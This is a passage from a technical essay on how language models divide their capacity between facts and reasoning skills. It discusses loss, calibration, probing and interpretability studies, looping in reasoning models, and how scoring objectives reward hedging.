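Both tasks are much easier than choosing a lemma. Storing twice as many independent facts takes twice the capacity, but a procedure can cover new cases without taking more. The capacity a procedure needs may still depend on the subject matter. *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning* (2025) studied models that combine facts without writing out the steps. The size of the smallest model that reasoned as well as the data allowed grew in proportion to a measure of how hard the graph of facts is to search. Skills also appear in real mathematical text at many frequencies, so we shouldn't expect a model to learn them all at once.

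The biographies still allow a rough estimate of how much capacity the lemma skill could use and still be worth learning. The 70-million-parameter model began to learn the biographies when each appeared about once per 110 million tokens. At that frequency, using one bit of capacity was worthwhile if it saved one bit of loss per 110 million tokens. Solving the lemma step saves about 3,300 bits over that many tokens, so the skill is worthwhile for this model only if it takes up less than 3,300 bits of capacity, or about 400 bytes. That seems far too little for a derivation built from scratch. The estimate assumes that procedures and facts use capacity in the same way, which no one has established.

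### Gwern's case for the last bits

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern argues that what competes for a network's capacity changes as the network gets better. A model that guesses letters at random has a loss of 8 bits per character. Learning how common each letter is brings this down to about 5 bits, learning words to 3 or 4, and learning which words go together to below 3. The network can gain from each of these regularities only once. Further reductions have to come from learning harder things, such as whether ice cream in a freezer melts, or what each guest at a dinner party is scheming to get from the others.

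Gwern estimated that people predict text with a loss of about 0.7 bits per character. He thought the remaining gap of more than 0.4 bits between models and people contained everything that models failed to understand. If a model could predict every text as well as a person, including dialogues, mathematics lessons and trick questions, he saw no basis for denying that it understood them. He compared the rare hard tokens to the few decisions in a life that land someone in jail, which barely change the average quality of that person's decisions but matter far more than the average suggests. Interconnects similarly argues that small reductions in loss may be disproportionately valuable.

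He also explains how a procedure can displace memorised answers. An algorithm for addition would take up as much capacity as tens of thousands of stored sums, so the network may memorise sums early in training instead. But there are 100 million ways to add two numbers below 10,000, and storing each result separately would take about 1.4 billion bits. Most of these sums are too rare to be worth storing individually. An algorithm helps with all of them, so its value depends on how often addition occurs overall.

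This argument is compatible with the knapsack result, because the gain from using more capacity on common patterns does shrink. But reasoning also competes with an enormous number of obscure facts, and the network may run out of capacity before it runs out of facts to learn. Gwern's own reasons for doubt included the possibility that a model would keep absorbing facts and surface patterns without ever getting to reasoning, or that the subtler patterns would need more text than exists.

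Buck and colleagues found that models now beat people on average at guessing the next word, but Gwern's conclusion requires a model to match people on every text.

### One skill at many decision points

A network that can check whether a condition holds can use this skill to choose a lemma, find a bug or predict how a judge will rule. The comparison so far has considered only choosing a lemma. Suppose the check lowers the loss by only 0.2 nats per use but helps at one token in 400. It then lowers the average loss by 0.0005 nats per token, as much as the regularity about contractions does.

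Reuse also reduces the amount of new capacity that rarer skills need. If nine tenths of the capacity needed to choose the lemma already serves other purposes, only the remaining tenth has to compete for room. The skill's disadvantage against the contractions then shrinks from a factor of 24 to 2.4. The 400-byte limit also becomes easier to meet, because it applies only to the capacity the network has to add.

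In a small example of this, Minniti and colleagues trained a network on 32 tasks, each combining a parity specific to that task with a parity shared by all 32. The answer was 0 if both parities were odd, and 1 otherwise. Hedging without knowing either parity gives a loss of 0.81 bits. On one task they tracked in detail, the loss fell to about half a bit when the network learned the specific parity, which settles the answer half the time, and then to near zero when it learned the shared parity, which all 32 tasks had been rewarding.

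But a network doesn't always learn the reusable part first. In another experiment, some questions asked for a simple parity and others for a result built on it. The networks learned the simple parity first when the two kinds were about equally common, but when the second kind was five times as common, they learned most of those questions first, apparently without building on the simple parity. Common types of proof could similarly lead a network to learn special-purpose tricks instead of a general method.

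A step that combines several skills also fails if any one of them fails. If it needs five skills that each work 90% of the time, and failures are independent, it works 59% of the time. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) describes earlier work showing that performance on such combinations can improve suddenly even when each skill improves smoothly.

*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) provides some direct evidence that useful computations carry over between very different kinds of data. The researchers trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model first on 164 million tokens generated by cellular automata whose update rules are small neural networks, and then on text. The model predicted text better than one that had started with 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary language, and did better on the grade-school word problems in the GSM8K benchmark.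 The automata contain no facts about the world, so the benefit must come from something more general. But the gains in reasoning were modest, and the researchers don't yet know when or why they occur.

### Whether lower loss means better reasoning

If Gwern is right, small reductions in loss should bring better reasoning. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) found that a model's loss on held-out text very consistently predicted its results on other tasks, regardless of the model's size or which of several methods was used to stretch a limited supply of text. But for mathematics and programming problems, the researchers measured the loss on a reference answer, because small models almost never solve the problems. A model can lower that loss by predicting the routine wording of a solution while still hedging at the hard step.

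Chess provides a cleaner test, because puzzles measure whether the model finds the right moves. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) trained models on human games with various fixed computing budgets. For each budget, the split between model size and data that gave the lowest loss on human games was also close to the best for solving puzzles. This supports Gwern, but style and general knowledge compete little for the model's capacity in chess records, because almost every token is part of a move that someone had to choose.

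Models with similar losses can reason differently. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) varied weight decay, a setting that pulls weights towards zero during training, then fine-tuned the models on reasoning tasks. Lower loss usually went with better reasoning, but some models with nearly the same loss performed differently, and some with lower loss did worse. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (Hang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) found that starting from smaller random weights improved training in general and reasoning most of all. So how a network uses its capacity depends on more than what its training text rewards.

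The clearest sign of competition comes from mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks but use only a few of them for each token. Adding sub-networks therefore raises the total number of parameters but not the number active at each token. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) found that as total parameters rose, training loss kept falling and performance on tasks that depend on memory improved. Performance on mathematical word problems stopped following this trend, and neither reinforcement learning nor more computation when answering removed the difference. We would expect this if the added parameters mostly store facts and common associations.

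Even so, loss and reasoning tend to improve together with scale, because a larger network has room for more facts and more reasoning skills.

### Larger networks and more mathematics

With the exponent that Gu and colleagues measured, a network ten times as large learns facts that are about 14 times as rare. If skills follow the same rule, a network just large enough to learn the contractions would have to grow about 16-fold before the lemma was worth learning, assuming both take the same capacity. The most capacity worth using on the lemma would rise from 3,300 bits in a 70-million-parameter network to about 9 million bits in a 70-billion-parameter one. This is a long extrapolation from small models, but Gu and colleagues did find a similar pattern in the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 models, using Wikipedia page views to estimate how common each fact was. The slope varied between model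 families.

Changing the training text can have the same effect without a larger network. Suppose mathematical writing makes up 1% of the text and contains one such lemma step per 1,000 tokens, which gives the earlier rate of one in 100,000. Raising math's share to 24% would make the lemma about as valuable as the contractions. A smaller increase may do nothing for a small model but help a large one a great deal.

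The mathematics included in the training text also matters. Text from many new fields adds terminology and theorems that compete for capacity too, while more examples that need the same checks make those checks more valuable. Code should help with mathematics to the extent that both require the network to track quantities and test conditions. As networks grow and train on more mathematics and code, they should first get better at using short checks that are useful elsewhere to rule out lemmas. They should learn long derivations used in only one field much later, and only if those derivations fit into a forward pass and gradient descent can find them.

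## What trained models do at hard steps

A network that learns simple regularities long before derivations should hedge at most hard steps, and hedge well. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) tested whether base models do this by comparing a model's confidence in an answer with how often the answer is right, including when the answer takes several tokens and can be worded in many ways.

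### Grouping answers by meaning

A model can name the capital of France with "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence, so the probability of any one string is a poor measure of how likely the model is to answer Paris. Nakkiran and colleagues gave each model five answered questions followed by a new one. They drew 50 responses at random from the model's own probabilities and grouped those with the same meaning. For mathematics, a program extracted the final number or expression from each response and compared them directly. For other subjects, a second language model reduced each response to a short answer and judged which ones matched.

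The model's confidence is the share of the 50 responses that fall in the largest group. If 35 of them mean Paris, the confidence is 70%. The model is calibrated at that level if the largest group's answer is correct on 70% of the questions where its confidence is 70%. Grouping responses by meaning removes the uncertainty about wording that makes a model's raw loss at a lemma hard to interpret.

### Why training should remove miscalibration

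Suppose a model has a confidence of 70% on some set of questions but is right on only 60% of them. It could lower its loss by reducing the probability of every response in the largest group whenever its confidence is 70%. Let c be the confidence and a the share of these questions on which the largest group is right. If the model multiplies the probability of each response in that group by e^τ, then rescales all the probabilities so that they sum to one, its average loss changes by

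ln(1 − c + c·e^τ) − aτ

The slope of this expression at τ = 0 is c − a, and the curve is convex. A small adjustment therefore lowers the loss whenever confidence and accuracy differ, and no adjustment helps when they are equal. In the example, the best adjustment lowers the confidence to 60% and reduces the loss by 0.023 nats per question. Nakkiran and colleagues prove more generally that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no rule for rescaling the largest group according to its confidence would lower the loss.

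The rest of their argument is partly conjecture. They assume that training produces every improvement of this kind that the model can easily learn. Learning the adjustment is harder than the formula suggests, because the model has to apply it one token at a time, starting with the first word of the response. It must therefore estimate, from the question alone, how likely its response is to end up in the largest group. For this it needs only a forecast of its own answer, not the right answer. The researchers prove that if such forecasts are available at every point in the response, a small additional circuit can turn them into the adjusted probabilities.

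From this they predicted that base models would be calibrated when answering directly, but not necessarily when writing out their reasoning first. They had no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning, which doesn't train on log-loss.

### Direct answers and written-out reasoning

The researchers tested models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from GSM8K (grade-school word problems), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition-level math problems), TriviaQA (trivia) and SimpleQA (factual questions selected to be hard for OpenAI's models). The examples in the prompt showed bare answers, full sentences or, for mathematics, written-out reasoning. The researchers also tested instruction-tuned versions of the models, for a total of more than 650 experiments.

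Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including those with a billion parameters or fewer. Their calibration was similar whether they gave a bare answer or a sentence, as we would expect if calibration depends on forecasting the answer and not on its phrasing. Many of the instruction-tuned models were overconfident.

Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the condition behind their prediction. They attached a small adapter to each of five Qwen2.5 base models and trained it to predict the distribution of the model's answers from a GSM8K question alone. The models whose answers the adapter could predict well were also well calibrated. The worst results on both measures came mostly when the models wrote out their reasoning, because the adapter then has to predict the final answer without the steps that produce it.

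### The mathematics results

On both mathematics datasets, the base models were calibrated when they gave the answer immediately. On problems where a model gave its most likely answer a probability of 20%, for example, that answer was right about 20% of the time. Some models, especially the Qwen ones, wrote out their reasoning even after five examples of bare answers. The researchers excluded these responses, so the result reflects what the models can do without working through the problem in text.

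When they wrote out their reasoning, the same base models became underconfident. On GSM8K, the most common final answer was almost always right, but it often had only a modest share of the 50 responses. For example, if 30 responses reach the right number and the other 20 go wrong in various ways, the model's confidence is 60%, although the most common answer on problems like this is right nearly every time. A model that reasons in text can't predict its final answer before it starts writing, so it has no easy way to correct its confidence at the first word.

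The calibration results cover only the most common answer. A model that assigns 40% probability to its most likely lemma and is right 40% of the time passes the test even if it divides the other 60% among lemmas that can't work. Nakkiran and colleagues consider calibration over all the answers too much to expect when there are many. They also expect their result to hold only for questions that resemble the training text, which excludes, for example, a dataset built around common misconceptions.

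### Calibration without solving

A model can be perfectly calibrated without solving anything. The even hedge over eight lemmas is calibrated, and so were the path-star networks that hedged evenly over the possible first nodes. The rescaling theorem allows this because it rules out only improvements that a model could make by adjusting its confidence, not those that require finding the answer.

Results from real models fit this. Nakkiran and colleagues found no correlation between accuracy and calibration error among base models that answered directly. A model that rarely got the answer right was about as well calibrated as a strong one, so you can't tell from calibration error which of the two solves more problems.

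Calibrated predictors can differ in sharpness, or how concentrated their probability is. If a predictor's whole distribution is calibrated, its average loss equals the average entropy of the distributions it states, so a sharper calibrated predictor always has a lower loss. Suppose one model always hedges evenly over eight lemmas, while a second finds the right lemma with certainty in half of all proofs and hedges the same way in the rest. The second model's average loss is 1.04 nats, half that of the first, and its first choice is right 56% of the time. A third model could match that accuracy by putting 56% on its first choice in every proof and dividing the rest evenly over the other seven, but its loss would be 1.54 nats. All three models are calibrated. The second and third also have the same average confidence, so we can tell them apart only by looking at how confidence varies from proof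 to proof.

Sharpness is evidence of solving only if the model is also calibrated, because an overconfident model can be sharp and wrong. Even then, a sharp answer can come from memory, as it usually does for trivia questions and might for well-known mathematics problems. So the best evidence is a sharp, accurate prediction on a new problem whose answer the model can't have memorized from its training data.

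A model lowers its loss far less per question by correcting its confidence than it would by solving the hard step. But the same correction works on every question where the model is overconfident in the same way, while solving a step requires a computation suited to that step.

### Planning in a small network

Researchers can look at a network's internal state to find out whether it computes an answer before writing one. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, did this with a 12-layer network that had the design of GPT-2 Small and that they had trained from scratch on artificial word problems. Each problem described, in randomly ordered sentences, how quantities such as the number of backpacks in a classroom depended on each other, and asked for one of those quantities. The solution computed the necessary quantities one by one. All the arithmetic was modulo 23 to keep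 the calculations easy.

The difficulty is choosing what to compute next. Suppose a problem defines X as 3 + 2, E as 3 + X and Y as X + 2, and asks for Y. After computing X, the solution could compute either E or Y, but only Y is needed. A predictor that identifies which quantities are ready to compute, but not which are necessary, would hedge evenly between the two and incur a loss of 0.69 nats. The training solutions never included an unnecessary quantity, so a predictor that traces the dependencies back from the question can avoid this loss. When several necessary quantities are ready, the solution can compute them in any order, so even a perfect solver has to hedge.

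The network solved 99% of new problems of the kind it had trained on, and its correct solutions contained almost no unnecessary steps. It couldn't have done this by memorising solution templates, because the harder version of the dataset had at least 90 trillion of them and none of the templates in the test set appeared in training. It also did well on problems that needed more steps than any in its training data.

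Ye and colleagues then trained probes, which are simple classifiers that try to read a property from a network's internal state. They froze the network, added the description of a quantity to the end of the problem, and trained a linear classifier and a small change to the network's input layer to tell whether that quantity was necessary. Before the network had written any of the solution, the probe was right 99.8% of the time on 15-step problems, the longest in the training set, and 94.7% of the time on 23-step problems. Other probes could read which quantities the solution had already computed, their values, and which ones were ready to compute next. The same method worked much less well on a network with random weights, so the information came from what the network had learned, not from the probes.

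The network's mistakes provide better evidence that it uses this information. When the researchers replaced the question at the end of a problem with a different one, the network sometimes added unnecessary quantities to otherwise correct solutions. Before the network wrote its first word, the probe had already wrongly classified about half to five sixths of these as necessary, compared with at most about a tenth of quantities overall.

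Probing also showed that the network had computed which quantities depended on which, even where the question made this irrelevant. This is useful when the question comes last, because the network can do part of the work while it reads the problem. But networks that saw the question first did the same. Ye and colleagues see this as a skill beyond what the training data required. It may also be easier to learn one computation that covers all the quantities than one that applies only to the relevant ones.

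A probe can show that a classifier is able to extract information from a network, but this doesn't mean the network uses it. The network also processes the description of a quantity before the probe classifies that quantity, so it might compute only then whether the quantity is necessary. The correlation with later mistakes makes a purely accidental pattern unlikely, but it doesn't establish causation.

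The setting also favoured solving much more than ordinary text does. The network trained only on these problems, so no obscure facts competed for its capacity, and the problems came in many lengths, which gave it easy cases to start from. Depth still mattered. A network with 16 narrow layers solved longer problems than one with 4 wide layers and twice as many parameters, although both wrote out their solutions.

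### Tracing computations in a production model

Researchers at Anthropic have gone beyond probing by changing a model's internal state and observing what it writes. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in 2024. They built an approximate copy whose parts, called features, often respond to a recognisable concept, such as a particular word or a number ending in 5. They traced which features influenced which others in the copy, then checked the result by strengthening or suppressing the same features in the original model.

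Researchers found that when Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with those for capitals to produce "Austin". Replacing the Texas features with California ones changes the answer to "Sacramento". They also found a more direct path from Dallas to Austin that bypasses Texas. The prediction therefore draws on both a derivation and a simple association, and a correct answer doesn't reveal how much each contributed.

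The model adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One estimates that the sum is near 92, and the other uses a memorised table of digit sums to determine that the sum ends in 5. Either path alone would leave the model hedging. If the estimate narrows the sum to the ten numbers from 88 to 97, and these are equally likely, the loss is 2.30 nats. The last digit alone leaves about twenty possible sums of two-digit numbers. Only 95 fits both, so combining the paths solves the problem. A solver can thus consist of parts that would each have been useful as a hedge before the others existed, and gradient descent needs this kind of gradual route.

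The features for adding 6 and 9 were also active on texts that contain no explicit addition. One was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which began publication around 1960. The model predicted the year of the volume by adding 36 to 1959. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced these features with ones for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. The model also used the features to predict the end time of an astronomical measurement and a cost in a financial table. This is direct evidence that a model can use one skill at many different decision points, including some in ordinary text.

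### Two rhymes at once

The same study shows how a model can represent several candidate words before it outputs one. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. The model then ended that line with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended the line with "habit" and changed the words leading up to it.

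They repeated the experiment on 25 other poems, adding features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break. In 70% of cases, the model ended the line with that word, often after restructuring the whole line. In the couplet, the change affected the last word only when made at the line break.

Poets usually choose a line's ending before writing its middle, so a model trained to predict human poems can predict the middle better if it prepares both rhymes. Each new word is then evidence for one ending over the other, just as the text of a proof is evidence for some of the eight experts over others. But Lindsey and colleagues didn't show that the strength of the two features matches the probability of the two words, so we can't tell whether the model weighs the candidates as a calibrated hedger would.

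Interventions, unlike probes, can show that a feature affects what the model writes, but they don't show how common such mechanisms are. The method gave satisfying explanations for about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems. The approximate copy also doesn't explain how the model decides which earlier tokens to attend to. Some changes had to be several times stronger than anything that occurs naturally. Haiku is also not a base model, so some of its planning may come from later training.

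### Answers without written reasoning

Preventing a model from writing out its reasoning is a more direct way to find out how much it can solve internally. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and AIME, a competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. When they erased each model's written reasoning and made it answer without it, accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Since accuracy can't start above 100%, every model solved at most 48% of the problems without its reasoning, and the one with the largest drop solved at most 18%.

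*Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports how accurately larger models do arithmetic, counting an answer as correct only if its first 15 significant digits are right. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with little or no reasoning and with maximum reasoning.

| Model | Addition, little or none | Addition, maximum | Multiplication, little or none | Multiplication, maximum |
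|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.6 | 98.4 | 14.2 | 97.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.2 | 91.0 | 20.6 | 42.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.2 | 84.0 | 13.6 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 74.6 | 92.4 | 20.2 | 63.6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 64.4 | 92.0 | 18.2 | 64.2 |

These figures give only a rough bound on what one forward pass can solve. A long number takes several tokens, so the model gets several passes and can use the digits it has already written. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro may also have done a little reasoning, because their lowest setting was "minimal" rather than "none". Both points suggest that a single pass can do less than these figures indicate. However, models that normally reason before answering may perform below their best when they can't, and models released since 2025 may do better. Requiring an exact answer also gives no credit for partial progress, which would lower the loss.

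He and colleagues also explain the drop theoretically. A network has a fixed number of layers, so as the input grows, some problems need more steps than it can perform in one pass, however it was trained. Their test case resembles tracking the order of five cards through a list of shuffles. There are 60 possible final orders, so a guess is right 1.7% of the time. Small networks that wrote down the order after each shuffle solved lists of every length tested, up to 128. Networks that had to answer at once did well only on short lists, and the length they could handle depended on their number of layers.

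The theory describes what happens as problems grow, so we can't use it to predict whether a large model can solve a particular lemma step. But the experiment matches the results for rule 30, which networks could apply 8 times in one pass but not 48. At a hard step in a proof, the number of serial steps may therefore matter more than how advanced the mathematics is.

### People and models at guessing the next token

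Although models solve so little in one pass, they predict text better than people do. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022), the paper version of the comparison by Buck, Fabien and Lawrence, 60 people guessed the next token in passages of web text and learned the right token after each guess. Over 18,530 guesses, they were right 29% of the time, while GPT-3 was right 56%. Even a model with 125 million parameters beat every participant. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and still scored only 26–32%.

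Part of the gap may come from the unfamiliar way models divide text into tokens. The gap narrowed considerably when Shlegeris and colleagues counted only whole-word tokens. The models' knowledge of rare names may also have contributed, since such names often take more than one token.

First guesses don't measure log-loss, so the researchers ran a second game with 54 people. Each round showed the beginning of a text and two possible next tokens, one real and one from GPT-2 Small, and the player stated how likely each was to be the real one. The researchers combined these answers with GPT-2's probabilities to estimate the players' average loss without asking them to rate all 50,000 tokens. People again did worse than GPT-2 Small. The estimate is rough because it rests on 120 tokens and players could choose from only 11 probabilities. Some players also found the scoring confusing, and people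 tend to be poorly calibrated.

GPT-2 wrote much less coherent text than people do, so its advantage at prediction can't have come from better reasoning. Shlegeris and colleagues point out that predicting text requires weighing all the plausible continuations, while writing it requires finding only one reasonable continuation. Predicting web text also takes more factual knowledge than one person can remember. Bachmann and Nagarajan add that a model could have this advantage and still plan poorly.

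Hard steps are too rare to have decided the result. If one token in 1,000 required real problem-solving, a person who got all of them right would gain only a tenth of a percentage point on a model that got them all wrong, while GPT-3 led by 27 points.

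## What hedging does once the model writes, and how later training changes it

A good hedge scores well at predicting the next token partly because the text then reveals the right one. When a model writes, the program samples a token from the model's probabilities, and the model continues from that token whether or not it was right. If a model hedges evenly over eight lemmas and only one works, it picks the right one an eighth of the time and otherwise continues the proof with a lemma that doesn't apply.

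The chance that a model writes a particular continuation is e^(−L), where L is its total loss on that continuation in nats. Suppose a proof has four steps that each need one correct lemma, and at each step the model independently spreads its probability evenly over eight candidates. This hedging adds 8.32 nats to the loss, which is only 0.004 nats per token in a proof of 2,000 tokens, but it reduces the chance of picking all four lemmas correctly to 1 in 4,096.

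Developers can adjust the draw with a setting called temperature, T. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. At T = 1 it samples from the model's own probabilities, and at T = 0, known as greedy decoding, it always takes the most likely token. If a calibrated model gives the eight lemmas 40%, 20%, 10%, 10% and four times 5%, sampling at T = 1 picks the right one 23% of the time, while greedy decoding picks it 40% of the time. However, the most likely step sometimes makes no progress.

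### How a hedge turns into a loop

Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, sometimes repeat the same passage until they run out of space. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, trace part of this behaviour to hedging. Suppose that at a certain kind of point in a proof, mathematicians apply the right lemma 70% of the time and restate the goal the other 30%. A network can easily predict the restatement, but it can't tell which of eight equally common lemmas the proof needs. Their Proposition 3.1 gives the probabilities that minimise its log-loss:

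easy step: p

each hard step: (1 − p)/n

Here p is how often writers take the easy step, and n is the number of hard steps that the network can't tell apart. Since the network has to give the same probabilities in all these contexts, its average loss is

−p ln q₀ − [(1 − p)/n] Σ ln qᵢ

where q₀ is its probability for the easy step and qᵢ its probability for hard step i. This is the expected loss of a forecaster whose outcomes have probabilities p and (1 − p)/n, and log-loss is lowest when the forecaster states exactly those. The result also covers steps of several tokens, because the losses on the tokens add up to the loss on the step.

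In the example, the network assigns probability 0.3 to the restatement and 0.0875 to each lemma. These probabilities are calibrated, but the restatement is now the most likely single step. Writers make progress 70% of the time, but that 70% is split among the lemmas. Greedy decoding therefore restates the goal, reaches nearly the same point and may well restate it again. With p at 0.3, three indistinguishable lemmas are enough to make the restatement the most likely step.

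Pipis and colleagues tested this on a version of the path-star task, in which a network has to choose the right arm of a star-shaped graph. They put a separate start node before the centre and trained the network on random walks instead of direct paths. At every node, the walk moves towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumps back to the start with probability 0.3. Only the choice of arm at the centre is hard. With five arms, a network that can't tell which is right gives each a probability of 0.7/5, or 0.14, which is less than the 0.3 for jumping back, so greedy decoding should go back and forth between the start and the centre.

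A transformer with about 85 million parameters often looped in this way. With greedy decoding it reached the goal in only 5.48% of new graphs, compared with 20% for picking an arm at random. Higher temperatures made the loops much shorter, but accuracy rose only to about chance. The training walks never entered a wrong arm, so the network learned to return to the same arm after every reset. On graphs with shorter arms, it learned to favour the right arm, and greedy decoding didn't loop.

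The researchers then added exploration to the training walks. At the centre, the walk took the right arm with probability 0.5, one of the wrong arms with probability 0.2, and reset with probability 0.3. An even hedge still gives each arm a probability of 0.14, but the network could now learn to recover from a wrong choice. At temperature 1 it reached the goal 72.25% of the time, and its responses were 2.74 times as long as a perfect learner's (67.4 against 24.6 on average). Sampling lets the network escape the loop, but the network still enters the right arm far less often than one that has learned which arm is right.

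In another experiment, the training walks picked an arm at random, so the correct prediction was an even hedge across the arms. The network slightly favoured the same arms each time the walk returned to the centre. Greedy decoding therefore kept trying the same one or two arms and reached the goal in only 44% of graphs. At temperature 1, accuracy was about 99% and the walks were as short as a perfect learner's. Raising the temperature can make up for small errors in a hedge, but not for a failure to work out which step is right.

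### Loops in real reasoning models

Pipis and colleagues measured how often nine open reasoning models loop on problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. They counted a response as looping if the same 30-gram (30 consecutive words or tokens) appeared at least 20 times. The table shows the share of looping responses under greedy decoding.

| Model | Looping responses |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 76% |
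| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled Qwen 7B | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled Qwen 32B | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled Llama 8B | 54% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |
| OpenThinker3 1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3 7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |

The two OpenThinker3 models were trained to predict QwQ-32B's solutions. If they had matched its probabilities, they would loop about as rarely as it does. The 1.5B version looped on 51% of its responses to the hardest problems and 13% of those to the easiest. Both results fit the proposition, since a smaller model should confuse more steps and a harder problem should contain more steps to confuse. The Phi-4 models, however, looped more on easy problems, often because they had already found the answer and then kept writing that they would present it.

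One problem involves twelve letters grouped at random into pairs. OpenThinker3 1.5B kept repeating that the letters in each pair are in alphabetical order. The researchers cut its response just before the final loop and sampled 50 continuations each from this model and QwQ-32B at temperature 0.7. GPT-5, acting as judge, found a key insight in 34 of QwQ-32B's continuations and in only one of the smaller model's.

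So the smaller model gives useful steps too little probability, but this doesn't show that it spreads the missing probability over several similar steps. Pipis and colleagues acknowledge that their task leaves out much of what happens in real models. Real reasoning doesn't divide neatly into steps whose probabilities one can measure, and several causes of looping act at once. Each time a model repeats a passage, it also becomes more likely to repeat it again. QwQ-32B itself got stuck when it had to continue a passage in which the smaller model was already looping. The proposition therefore describes one way a loop can start, but these experiments don't show how many of the loops in the table start that way.

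### Searching a hedge by repeated sampling

Hedging has an advantage when a program can check the answers, because the model can then try again. A model that hedges evenly over eight lemmas picks the right one at least once in k attempts with probability 1 − (7/8)^k, which is 66% for 8 attempts and 99% for 35. Retrying works only if the model keeps enough probability on the right lemma. It also takes many more attempts when a proof has several hedged steps. With four such lemma choices, the model needs about 2,840 attempts for a 50% chance of at least one correct proof. If the program could check each lemma separately, the model would need 32 attempts on average.

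Overconfidence undermines this search. The table compares how often the right lemma is found at least once by the even hedge and by two versions of the solver that is right 70% of the time. The calibrated version gives its lemma a probability of 70%, and the overconfident one gives it 99%.

| Predictor | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even hedge | 12.5% | 73.7% | 100.0% |
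| Calibrated solver | 50.3% | 80.6% | 99.6% |
| Overconfident solver | 69.3% | 70.4% | 74.0% |

The overconfident solver does best on a single attempt, but over ten attempts it does worse than a predictor that can't do the derivation, because when its lemma is wrong, it gives the right one a probability of only 0.14%. Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025) reported the same problem in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*. As they continued to fine-tune a model on mathematics with log-loss, its success rate over many attempts fell, which they attributed to overconfidence. They proposed a modified loss that limits confidence.

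Although log-loss is a proper scoring rule, it rewards calibration only on the examples the model trains on. If a model has memorised the answers to a small set of problems, its near-certainty about them can carry over to new problems where it is wrong.

When the training text is varied, log-loss favours hedging that lets repeated sampling find a correct proof. Suppose a model's total loss on proofs exceeds an ideal predictor's by D nats on average. A short calculation with Markov's inequality shows that the fraction of proofs to which the model gives at most 1/N of the ideal predictor's probability is no more than (D + 0.37)/ln N. For example, if D is 2.08, the model underrates at most 35% of proofs by a factor of 1,000 or more. This guarantee weakens as texts get longer, because small errors in predicting the wording add to D even though they don't affect whether the proof works.

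*The Coverage Principle* (2025) gives a stronger account, based on coverage, which measures how much probability a pretrained model places on high-quality responses. In its theory, coverage is necessary and sufficient for later training and best-of-N sampling (drawing N responses and keeping the best) to succeed. Next-token training improves coverage without directly optimising it, and coverage generalises faster than log-loss, without the spurious dependence on length. On this account, log-loss can be a poor predictor of what a model will achieve later, because two models with the same loss can place different amounts of probability on good answers. If a model narrows 10,000 lemmas to eight, a search has only those eight left to try, even though the model hasn't solved the step.

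### What each objective rewards at the same lemma

Log-loss rewards the calibrated model that gives its top lemma 40% for stating its probabilities as they are. If it instead earned one point for writing the right lemma and nothing otherwise, it would average 0.23 points by sampling from its own probabilities and 0.40 by always writing the top lemma. Accuracy therefore rewards the model for dropping the other seven lemmas, although doing so doesn't make it any better at mathematics.

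Giving points only for correct answers also rewards guessing over admitting ignorance. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most benchmarks give no points for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-eight chance of being right then scores 0.125 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. They propose stating a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. An answer given with confidence c then has an expected score of c − (1 − c)t/(1 − t), which is positive only if c exceeds t. With t at 0.5, the one-in-eight guess loses 0.75 points on average.

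Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards also scores only success, but it lets the model write out its working first. The model writes a complete answer and earns a reward only if a checker accepts the result. It can test the conditions of each lemma in turn, so the derivation no longer has to fit into one forward pass. If two lemmas work, either one earns full marks, regardless of which the author preferred. But a checker that tests only the final answer also accepts a wrong derivation that happens to reach the right number.

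The main weakness of this reward is that the model has to find a correct answer before it can learn from one. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity or Precision?*, make the comparison exact by treating log-loss as reinforcement learning with one-token answers. If q(a) is the model's probability for token a, and x is the token in the text, then

∇ ln q(x) = Σ q(a) r(a) ∇ ln q(a), with r(x) = 1/q(x) and r(a) = 0 for every other token

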